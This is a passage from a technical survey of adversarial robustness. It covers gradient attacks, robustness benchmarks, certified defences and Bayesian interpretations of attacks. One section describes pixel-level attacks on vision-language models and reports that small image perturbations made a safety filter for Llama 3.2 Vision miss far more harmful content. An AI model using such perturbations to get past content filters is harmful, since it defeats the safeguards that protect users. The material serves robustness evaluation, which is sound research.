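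Croce and Hein avoid the dependence on scale with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(a_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here a_y is the logit of the correct label. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. The ratio requires at least three labels, so it does not apply to the toy classifier.

Croce and Hein compared the methods on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The figures are the average robust accuracy, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

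| Attack | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.8% | 50.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 48.5% |

Changing the loss lowered the measured accuracy by 4 to 5.5 points, while changing the step-size rule lowered it by only 1 to 2.

Doldo and colleagues report that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, and it did better on five of their seven CIFAR networks. But their Auto-PGD run left one of those networks, from Carmon and colleagues, with 69.4% accuracy. Croce and Hein had reduced the same network's accuracy to 61.7% with the same loss, fewer steps and no restarts. The difference is more likely due to a fault in Doldo and colleagues' set-up than to a weakness in Auto-PGD.

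An unlucky starting point can also make an attack fail, which is why Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times. If each random start has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent starts all fail. An evaluator can add starts until the measured accuracy stops falling. But restarts don't help much if the gradient is zero throughout the ball, because every run then lacks a direction to follow.

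### Four attacks in place of one

AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, run against nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that also uses gradients, run against nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that submits up to 5,000 modified images.

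AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and it counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. The table shows why it needs several attacks. It gives the accuracy that remained under attack for five CIFAR-10 defences, by Mądry, Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao with their respective colleagues, at an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Earlier figure | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
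|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The gradient attacks gave nearly the same results on Mądry's network but very different results on most of the others. On Xiao's network, random search did better than all three gradient attacks, which is one of the warning signs of masking. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Across all the deterministic networks, its result was never more than 12 points above the strongest attack's, while the largest gaps for the other three ranged from 59 to 89 points.

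Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for every network except one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, it came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. They also tested six randomised defences, three of them at two budgets. In seven of these nine cases, the published figure was more than 10 points too high. They averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step for three of the defences, but not for the other three, whose randomness had little effect.

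Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that an evaluation should include an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence.

### Differences between attacks and their implementations

*AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some with defences.

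For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack as the best known result. They then plotted accuracy against budget, both for each attack and for this best result, and compared the areas under the curves:

optimality = (A₀ε₀ − area for the attack) / (A₀ε₀ − area for the best result)

A₀ is the accuracy on unmodified images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best result reduces accuracy to zero. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%. Suppose a classifier gets three images right and the best known distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. An attack that finds 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4 scores (0.15 + 0.05 + 0)/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0), or 67%. The third image adds nothing to either sum, so the attack would get the same score if it had failed on that image. The score also can't reveal perturbations that every attack missed.

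The leading attacks, averaged over the networks for each dataset, were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | Optimality | ImageNet leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD |
| L2 | DDN, level with Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| L∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | Auto-PGD, targeted |

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack designed for L0, and PDPGD is a gradient attack that adjusts the weight on the perturbation's size as it runs. None of the leaders uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its length does not determine the step. Under L∞ the advantage over simpler methods was small, since the iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

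The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD for L1 scored 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with one library's version, which made five random starts by default instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss.

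Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. One library's DeepFool could fail when processing a batch of images, and another's L0 version of FMN crashed during the projection. The original code for a third attack crashed unless all its starting images were already misclassified. In one library, this attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of the CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the perturbation. The search must have failed on the other images, because unlimited changes can fool any classifier.

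### Robust accuracy on public benchmarks

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. It generally accepts only defences that have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the main sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified.

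The top CIFAR-10 network in their table of downloadable models, from 2024, correctly classifies 93.7% of unmodified images and 73.7% of images attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinary network scores 94.8% and 0% on the same tests, and Mądry's 2017 network scores 44.0% under AutoAttack. For an L2 budget of 0.5, the top network is from 2023 and scores 85.0% under attack.

Accuracy under attack is lower on ImageNet, even at half the L∞ budget. Doldo and colleagues (2025) ran plain PGD with a budget of 4/255 on five robust networks from *RobustBench*. Accuracy ranged from 42.7% to 67.5%, with Swin-L, a large vision transformer, at 59.3%. Only four of the five results were within one point of the benchmark's own figures, so each is best treated as an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy.

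High robust accuracy at one budget doesn't imply robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested three L∞-robust networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The networks classified 22% to 39% of them correctly, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across a wider set of image corruptions.

### Images given to vision-language models

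A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes an answer. PGD can attack it through the image because the loss on the answer has a gradient with respect to the pixels. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested untargeted L∞ attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs.

| Budget | LLaVA: correct answers | Llama 3.2 Vision: correct answers |
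|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama is more robust, since its accuracy fell by at most about 10 points. But two of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs appear in the results. Llama answered slightly more questions correctly at 128/255 than at 8/255, even though the larger ball contains the smaller one. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, but an attack that can choose any image should be able to mislead it more often than that.

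The set-up adds further uncertainty. Llama's accuracy without an attack was far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports for the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their implementation. They also counted an answer as correct if it contained a human answer or was part of one, which could hide some errors.

Earlier results that they review suggest that much smaller changes can be effective. A 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein manipulated the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, with a budget of only 1/255. In Meta's test of a safety filter for Llama 3.2 Vision, a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because the goals and measures differ, but they are another reason to suspect that the 2025 attack was weak.

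### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the label. Certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit. Croce and Hein include an MNIST network with both at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and certificates guarantee at least 93.32%. The true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

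Randomised smoothing provides certificates for almost any classifier. Croce and colleagues cite the version by Cohen and colleagues (2019) as an exception to their rule against random defences, because it comes with a proof. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the result of the vote:

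R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function.

The proof considers the worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap. Among all classifiers with the same p, the winning label loses the most probability when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half when ‖δ‖₂ < R.

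The toy classifier has a flat boundary. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to the source input gives log-odds with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A noisy copy therefore gets the original label with probability Φ(1.6), or 94.5%. The certified radius is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, which equals the L2 distance to the boundary. With a curved boundary, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance, so an image without a certificate may still be robust.

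In practice, one estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all the copies get the same label and σ = 0.25, a thousand copies certify a radius of 0.62 with 99.9% confidence, and a hundred thousand certify 0.95. Doldo and colleagues point out that such methods require a lot of computation for every prediction, whereas adversarial training adds computation only during training.

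A larger σ can extend the radius, but it hides more of the image, which tends to reduce accuracy. The certificate also uses the L2 norm, so covering the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 would require a radius of 1.74, nearly twice what a hundred thousand copies can certify at σ = 0.25. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including randomised smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large. Doldo and colleagues say that certified classifiers still need testing with attacks, because the software that computes the certificate may contain errors.

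## In what sense is the attack maximum a posteriori inference?

Inference works back from something observed to something unknown. An attack fits this form if we treat the target label t as the observation and the modified input x as the unknown. The attacker knows the source input x₀ and looks for the input near x₀ that best accounts for the classifier returning t.

### From Bayes' rule to the attack objective

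Suppose the classifier draws its answer at random from its softmax probabilities, so it returns t with probability p(t | x). Suppose also that a prior over inputs, p(x | x₀), gives the acceptability of each image before anyone runs the classifier. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(x | t, x₀) = p(t | x, x₀) p(x | x₀) / p(t | x₀)

The denominator is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect which x is best. One assumption simplifies the rest: given x, the label does not depend on x₀. The classifier satisfies this exactly, because it computes its answer from x alone. The posterior over inputs is then

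p(x | t, x₀) ∝ p(t | x) p(x | x₀)

The assumption would fail if t meant the true label of the photographed object. If x₀ is a photograph of a dog, any modified copy x also came from a photograph of a dog, so x₀ remains informative about t even when we know x. The posterior therefore describes the classifier's output and has no term for what the picture shows.

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

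−log p(x | t, x₀) = −log p(t | x) − log p(x | x₀) + constant

The first term on the right is the targeted cross-entropy loss. If the prior is proportional to exp(−λ‖x − x₀‖ₚ) inside the pixel box and zero outside it, the second term is λ‖δ‖ₚ plus a constant. The sum is then the objective of the penalised attack, and its minimiser is the MAP estimate.

| In the attack | In the inference |
|---|---|
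| Target label t | Observation |
| Modified input x | Unknown quantity |
| Classifier's probability p(t \| x) | Likelihood |
| Cross-entropy loss | Negative log likelihood |
| Norm penalty or budget, with the pixel box | Prior over inputs |
| Best modified input | MAP estimate |
| Gradient steps | Search for a posterior mode |

The method behind the digit grid in *Input Optimization* has no prior term, so it is maximum likelihood over inputs. The source digit only sets where the gradient steps begin. On the toy classifier, with log-odds s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5, the maximum-likelihood input in the pixel box is the corner (1, 0), where p(t | x) = 0.82. Without the box there is no maximum, because s can grow without bound. The method could also be called MAP with a uniform prior over the box, but that prior gives random static the same density as a well-formed digit, which helps to explain the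 blobs.

Fleuret gives one example with a prior and one without. To visualise what a network has learned, he starts from noise and maximises a label's logit minus a penalty on fine detail, which he describes as a "realistic" prior. This prior favours smooth images in general, so it needs no source input. His attack on the photograph of the Weimaraner has no penalty, and the image stays close to the original because the optimiser takes only 15 small steps.

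### Which prior belongs to which norm

Statisticians have long read penalties this way in regression. As *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) explains, adding ½λ‖β‖₂² to the loss of a linear model with coefficients β gives exactly the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. A larger λ gives a tighter prior, and as λ approaches zero the estimate approaches the unpenalised one. In an attack, the prior is centred on the source input instead of zero.

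| Size term | Prior density for δ, up to a constant | Name of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| λ‖δ‖₂² | exp(−λ‖δ‖₂²) | Gaussian, with variance 1/(2λ) for each pixel |
| λ‖δ‖₁ | exp(−λ‖δ‖₁) | Laplace, with scale 1/λ for each pixel |
| Limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | 1 inside the ball, 0 outside | Uniform on the ball |

The Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero change for each pixel, so the MAP estimate can leave many pixels exactly as they were. A Gaussian prior is flat at its peak, so the estimate usually changes every pixel slightly.

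The L0 norm does not fit the table, because if pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, almost every image in the box differs from x₀ in every pixel. The density exp(−λ‖δ‖₀) is then constant except on a set with zero volume, so it defines the uniform distribution. An L0 penalty gives a different prior only if unchanged pixels have a positive probability, for example because each pixel has 256 possible levels.

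A minimum-norm attack corresponds to a likelihood of 1 if the classifier's label is t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this likelihood by any prior that falls with distance from the original image gives a posterior that is highest at the closest image with label t. Gaussian, exponential and long-tailed priors in the L2 distance all give the toy perturbation (0.24, −0.32), which lies on the boundary. The attack therefore determines which norm the prior should use, but not how quickly the prior should fall.

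A fixed-budget attack has the opposite ambiguity. It has a definite prior but does not identify the likelihood, because any loss that falls as p(t | x) rises leads to the same best point. Only the penalised attack depends on the shapes of both the loss and the penalty, and even its solution has more than one statistical interpretation. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that, in a simple estimation problem with Gaussian noise, a penalised solution can also be the posterior mean under a different prior.

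### Projection and the other proximal steps

In projected gradient descent, the gradient step lowers the loss and the projection then applies the prior. Optimisation theory has a general form for such a second step, the proximal mapping. If the gradient step had size α and proposed the perturbation v, the proximal step chooses

new δ = the u that minimises −log prior(u) + ‖u − v‖₂² / (2α)

The result balances staying near the proposal against having a high prior density. With a uniform prior, the first term is constant inside the ball and infinite outside it, so the best u is the nearest point in the ball, and the step is a projection. For the other two priors, we find the step by setting the derivative to zero. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the step divides the proposal by 1 + α/σ². With a Laplace prior of scale b, it moves each pixel's change toward zero by α/b, stopping at zero.

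For example, an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 from the toy source input proposes (0.264, −0.352):

| Prior | What happens to the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an L2 ball with ε = 0.4 | Projection onto the ball | (0.240, −0.320) |
| Gaussian with variance 0.2 | Division by 1.5 | (0.176, −0.235) |
| Laplace with scale 0.5 | Each change shrinks by 0.2 | (0.064, −0.152) |

Projection does not change a proposal that is already inside the ball, while the other two rules shrink every proposal. The Laplace rule resembles projection onto an L1 ball, except that the projection recalculates the amount it subtracts so that the result just fits inside the ball.

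Taking sign steps under L∞ changes the route through the ball but leaves the objective, and so the posterior mode, as it was.

### A MAP estimate that fails as an attack

With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the MAP estimate for the toy classifier minimises

−log p(t | x) + ‖x − x₀‖₂² / (2σ²)

For a perturbation of size r along the weights, s = −2 + 5r. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = 5σ²(1 − p(t | x)), which can be solved by a few rounds of trial and error.

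| Prior variance σ² | MAP perturbation | Size | p(t \| x) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.184, −0.246) | 0.307 | 0.39 | Label unchanged |
| 0.16 | (0.240, −0.320) | 0.400 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.2 | (0.267, −0.356) | 0.445 | 0.56 | Target label |

With a variance of 0.1, the most probable input is one that the classifier does not label t. This can happen because the likelihood treats t as a random draw. An image with p(t | x) = 0.39 yields t in 39% of draws, and under a tight prior it is a better explanation of t than an image that has been changed more. An attacker who needs the label to change must therefore loosen the prior or use an all-or-nothing likelihood.

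In these terms, Carlini and Wagner's binary search over c adjusts the prior for each image until the classifier gives the MAP estimate the target label. A prior is supposed to be chosen before seeing the evidence, but this one is chosen using the attack's results. The final weight therefore reflects how hard the image was to attack and is little guide to how much distortion the attacker would have tolerated.

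### When the loss is not a likelihood

Many attacks don't use cross-entropy, and other losses may not be the logarithm of any probability. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is one example. For the toy classifier at the source input, with κ = 0, it is 2 for the target label and 0 for the other. If exp(−loss) were a probability, the two labels would have probabilities of 0.135 and 1, which sum to more than 1. Dividing both by their sum gives the softmax probabilities, 0.119 and 0.881, so with two labels, normalising exp(−loss) turns the margin loss into cross-entropy.

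Untargeted attacks have a similar problem. They usually minimise log p(y | x), where y is the correct label, which amounts to using 1/p(y | x) as the likelihood. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) does this in a MAP derivation and calls 1/p(y | x) a conditional likelihood. But 1/p(y | x) is never less than 1, so it can't be a probability. An untargeted attacker wants any label except y, which has probability 1 − p(y | x), so a MAP attack would minimise −log(1 − p(y | x)).

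The Gibbs posterior covers all these cases by dropping the requirement for a likelihood:

p(x | t, x₀) ∝ exp(−γ ℓ(x, t)) p(x | x₀)

Here ℓ is any loss for which the right-hand side has a finite total, and γ is the inverse temperature. With cross-entropy and γ = 1, this reduces to the ordinary posterior. In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) use this form with a uniform prior on the ball and acknowledge that their exponential factor is not a usual likelihood.

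Bissiri, Holmes and Walker developed the general theory for parameters estimated from data in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013). They argue that the Gibbs posterior is the only coherent way to update beliefs from a loss when the statistical model is wrong. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) points out that the exponential factor need not describe how any observation arises.

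This freedom leaves γ with no natural value. The mode depends only on the product of γ and the prior variance. For the toy classifier, γ = 1 with variance 0.2 and γ = 10 with variance 0.02 give the same MAP perturbation, (0.267, −0.356). But the second posterior is much narrower, with a standard deviation along the direction of the weights of about 0.09, compared with 0.30 for the first, as estimated from the curvature at the mode. An attack that returns only the mode gives no reason to prefer one setting over the other. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the weight on the loss has to be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its probabilistic meaning.

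### Counterfactual explanations as Gibbs posteriors

The fullest treatment of this kind of MAP reading comes from work on explaining automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would give a desired output. If a model refuses someone insurance, the explanation might be that a higher income would have led to approval. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, starts from the usual way of finding such a change, which is to minimise

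λ · loss(f(x), desired output) + distance(x₀, x)

Kinjo's main proposition is that the minimiser of the objective is the MAP estimate of a Gibbs posterior with γ = λ and a prior proportional to exp(−distance). This follows because the exponential function is increasing, so exp(−objective) is largest where the objective is smallest. One can instead fix γ at 1 and move the weight into the prior's variance. If the loss is never negative, the posterior has a finite total whenever the prior does.

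Kinjo also derives the Gibbs posterior without any appeal to likelihood. Among all distributions q over modified inputs, it is the one that minimises

average loss under q + (1/γ) · KL(q ‖ prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from the prior. A larger γ gives this divergence less weight relative to the loss, so the distribution concentrates where the loss is low.

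Once there is a whole distribution, the mode is only one way to choose a point from it. Kinjo compares three:

- **The MAP estimate**, which is the usual counterfactual explanation.
- **The Bayes decision**, which minimises the average discrepancy from inputs drawn from the posterior. If the discrepancy is squared distance, the answer is the posterior mean.
- **A risk-averse choice**, called CVaR-CE. It adds random noise to each candidate, to imitate a change that someone carries out imperfectly, and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes.

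The experiments used regression models, mostly ensembles of decision trees, and aimed for an output at the 90th percentile of the training data. On simulated data with two inputs, Kinjo drew 20,000 candidates from a Gaussian prior around one source input, weighted them by exp(−loss) and resampled 2,000 of them. With ten inputs, Kinjo drew 35,000 candidates and resampled 3,000. For comparison, Kinjo minimised the objective directly from 20 starting points. In the table, robustness is the share of random disturbances after which the output still counted as a success.

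| Choice of point | Loss, 2 inputs | Distance | Robustness | Loss, 10 inputs | Distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated MAP | 0.43 | 1.13 | 45.5% | 1.82 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Posterior mean | 3.65 | 0.50 | 0% | 1.01 | 0.93 | 19% |
| CVaR-CE | 0.12 | 1.33 | 46.5% | 0.04 | 3.25 | 97.5% |
| Direct minimisation | 0.01 | 1.16 | 48.5% | 0.02 | 1.47 | 54% |

The posterior mean did badly with two inputs because the successful inputs form more than one cluster along a curve, and the average of points on a curve can lie off the curve. The risk-averse choice gained most with ten inputs but required a much larger change.

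The proposition implies that the MAP estimate and the direct minimiser coincide, but with ten inputs they were far apart. Kinjo attributes the gap to the sampling and to the estimate of the mode, which was based on how densely the samples clustered. The reported loss and distance imply that even the posterior mean had a higher exact posterior density than the estimated mode. The density estimate was also unnecessary, because the unknown normalising constant is the same for every sample. One can calculate exp(−loss − distance) for each sample and keep the one with the highest value.

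Kinjo repeated the comparison on ten years of monthly Google searches in Japan, looking for changes in related searches that would raise predicted interest in the manga *One Piece*. With ten inputs and 106 starting months, the estimated MAP point had an average loss of 0.3, compared with 0.9 for CVaR-CE and 24.9 for the mean. The MAP point's robustness was 46%, compared with 76% for CVaR-CE. Every posterior sample counted as a success, up from 44% in the simulation with two inputs.

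The perfect score has more to do with units than with the method, which illustrates the calibration problem. The search data run from 0 to 100, the loss is a squared error, and γ stayed at 1. A candidate that barely succeeded, with a loss of 15, therefore had e⁻¹⁵, or about three ten-millionths, of the exponential weight of a perfect one. In the simulation with two inputs, a candidate that barely succeeded had a loss of 0.25 and 78% of the weight of a perfect one. In a separate simulated test, raising γ from 0 to 2 increased the average share of successful samples from 9% to 68%.

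Kinjo's framework can also average the exponential factors of several models. With ten inputs, using three models instead of one lowered the share of successful samples on the search data from 100% to 84%, which reveals disagreement that isn't visible with a single model. The average doesn't guarantee success on all three models, and at a high γ it favours inputs that work for at least one of them.

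### An explanation and an attack with the same objective

The search for a counterfactual explanation uses the same objective as a penalised attack. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares a popular explanation method with DeepFool and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The method minimises the squared difference between the classifier's score and a target score, plus λ times the distance from the original input. When the score is linear, the method moves the input along the weight vector, as the attacks do.

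Their condition for exact agreement mistakenly sets λ to a positive value, but the methods agree only as λ approaches zero. With squared L2 distance and a target score of 0, their formula gives a perturbation of size 10/(25 + λ) on the toy classifier. When λ = 1, the size is 0.385, which leaves the input just short of the boundary.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested the methods on records about income and bail decisions. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings. For neural networks, the average rank correlation between the explanation method and the two gradient attacks was 0.92 or higher. The average fell as low as 0.63 between different types of method, such as a gradient attack and an explanation method that searches through a generative model.

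Researchers disagree about whether adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations differ in anything but purpose. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) treats them as formally equivalent and proposes that they differ in whether the input features mean something to people. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points to different requirements. An attack on an image should be imperceptible, whereas an explanation should involve few changes, all of which a person could actually make.

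Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the decisive difference between the two is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. If a classifier labels every image correctly, one can still take an image of a 3 and search for the closest image labelled 9, and the result shows where the boundary between the digits lies. But that image really is a 9, and the classifier has no adversarial examples because it makes no mistakes. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual explanation should be the closest alternative, while an attack only needs to be close enough. An explanation that isn't the closest could include an irrelevant change, such as a different gender on a loan application, and so suggest a false cause.

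Freiesleben's argument also applies to the posterior, which depends on the classifier's probability and a distance but not on the correct label. A posterior mode can be an adversarial example, a valid counterfactual explanation or a meaningless image, and one has to look at the image to know which.

### Tolerance instead of belief

In the coin example, the prior was a claim about the world that someone could disprove by counting trick coins. A norm ball specifies how much change the attacker will accept. It doesn't describe how real photographs arise, since they aren't made by adding uniform noise to x₀. Kinjo likewise treats the distance prior as the user's choice, not a description of how data arise. On this view, the posterior is a way to choose among several valid solutions and involves no inference about an unknown fact.

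Some defences do involve an unknown fact. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) treats a modified image as the observation and the original clean image as the unknown. Its prior is a diffusion model, a generative model trained on images, so it represents a belief about real data. The MAP estimate is then a guess about an image that existed, and that guess could be right or wrong.

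The attacker's objective can also be read as a decision problem, which needs no prior. Lowering the loss is a benefit, a larger perturbation carries a larger penalty, and the attacker looks for the best balance. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) models attackers in roughly this way, as maximisers of expected utility. The defender is the one who needs beliefs, because they have to weigh the possible originals of a suspicious input without knowing the attacker's utilities.

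PGD can also stop at a local mode, so the attack may not find the posterior's maximum. This is a familiar limitation of MAP estimation, and *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) acknowledges it for its own method, along with the information lost by summarising a whole distribution with one point. A single PGD run may also represent the posterior poorly, since Mądry and colleagues' runs ended far apart in the ball despite having similar losses.

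### A mode depends on the coordinates

There is also a mathematical difference between a posterior density and an attack objective. A density measures probability per unit of volume. If we describe the same images in new coordinates u, volumes stretch in some places and shrink in others, so the density needs a correction factor:

density in u = density in x × |dx/du|

Here |dx/du| is the Jacobian determinant, the local ratio of volumes. Unless it is the same everywhere, the density's highest point can move to a different image. An objective has no such factor because it assigns a number to each image, so Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution leaves the best image unchanged.

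The effect can determine whether the toy attack succeeds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure light intensity, and let u contain their square roots, which is roughly how image files encode brightness. The posterior is the same distribution as before, with a Gaussian prior of variance 0.2 on x.

| Method | Resulting image, as values of x | p(t \| x) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density in x | (0.767, 0.144) | 0.56 | Target |
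| Highest density in u | (0.928, 0.355) | 0.47 | Original |
| Lowest attack objective, searched over x or u | (0.767, 0.144) | 0.56 | Target |

*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) makes the same point about network weights and warns that the predictions of a MAP estimate can change dramatically with the coordinates. Maximum likelihood does not have this problem because, as *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) explains, a likelihood is not a density in the unknown quantity and so acquires no correction factor when the coordinates change. The digit grid's objective has no prior, so it is unaffected.

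*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) calls the issue subtle but says it disappears in applications if the unknown quantity is divided into meaningful steps. Digital images are already divided this way, usually into 256 levels per pixel value. Each image then has a probability instead of a density, and renaming the levels doesn't change that probability. But someone still has to choose each level's prior probability, and equal steps in file value are unequal steps in light intensity.

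Another remedy is to fix the measure of volume. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) defines a MAP estimate that is the same in all coordinates, and *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* derives the volume from a chosen measure of distance. An attack already uses a distance, its norm on pixel values. If we measure volume in those pixel coordinates, the invariant MAP estimate is the attack's solution. The MAP reading therefore still holds despite the objection, but the norm both shapes the prior and fixes the coordinates in which "most probable" has a meaning.

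### What the probabilistic reading adds

Reading the attack as maximum a posteriori inference adds very little for an attacker who wants one image, because the objective, the gradients and the result are the same under either description. The proposition connecting the two descriptions is a change of notation. Kinjo regards it as a justification for minimising distance, but it would justify that choice only if there were an independent reason to believe the prior.

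The reading is more useful for examining the constraint. Scrambling the positions of a perturbation's pixel values leaves every Lp norm unchanged, so the corresponding priors assign equal density to a smooth shadow and a scatter of dots made of the same pixel values, even though people looking at the pictures might not find them equally acceptable. Once we see the norm as a prior, we can replace it with a better one, as Zhang and colleagues do with a learned image model.

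Reading the attack as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference also defines a posterior over inputs that the attack does not return. On the toy classifier with a prior variance of 0.1, the MAP estimate keeps its original label, but if we ignore the pixel box, about 35% of the posterior probability belongs to inputs that the classifier assigns to the target.

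## What changes if perturbations are sampled instead of optimised?

An attack returns one point from the posterior over inputs. A sampler draws many modified inputs at random, and over a long enough run it draws from each part of the norm ball in proportion to that part's posterior probability. Langevin sampling is a common way to do this, and it looks almost the same as projected gradient descent (PGD).

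### Two differences in the update

Let g be the gradient of the correct label's loss with respect to the input, which an untargeted attack follows upwards, and let Π be the projection onto the allowed set. The two updates are:

PGD under L∞: δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(g) ]
Projected Langevin: δ ← Π[ δ + h · g + √(2h/γ) · ξ ]

Here h is the step size, γ is the inverse temperature, and ξ contains a new standard normal draw for every pixel value at every step. After many small steps, the perturbations follow a density proportional to exp(γ × loss) inside the ball, which is the Gibbs posterior with a uniform prior. As γ grows, the noise shrinks, and in the limit the update becomes ordinary projected gradient ascent.

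Suppose we sample perturbations for the toy classifier, replacing the loss with the log-odds s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5, so that g = (3, −4). With h = 0.01 and γ = 10, each step moves the two pixels by 0.03 and −0.04 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.045 to each. This standard deviation is larger than either movement, but the noise partly cancels over many steps. Without the projection, 25 steps would move the first pixel by 0.75, with a noise standard deviation of only 0.22.

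The sampler needs the raw gradient because the size of each component determines how strongly the density favours changing that pixel. With sign steps, the toy sampler would replace both weights with values of size 1 and draw from a density proportional to exp(γ(δ₁ − δ₂)). For a deep network, the vector of gradient signs generally isn't the gradient of any log-density.

### Guarantees when the loss is not concave

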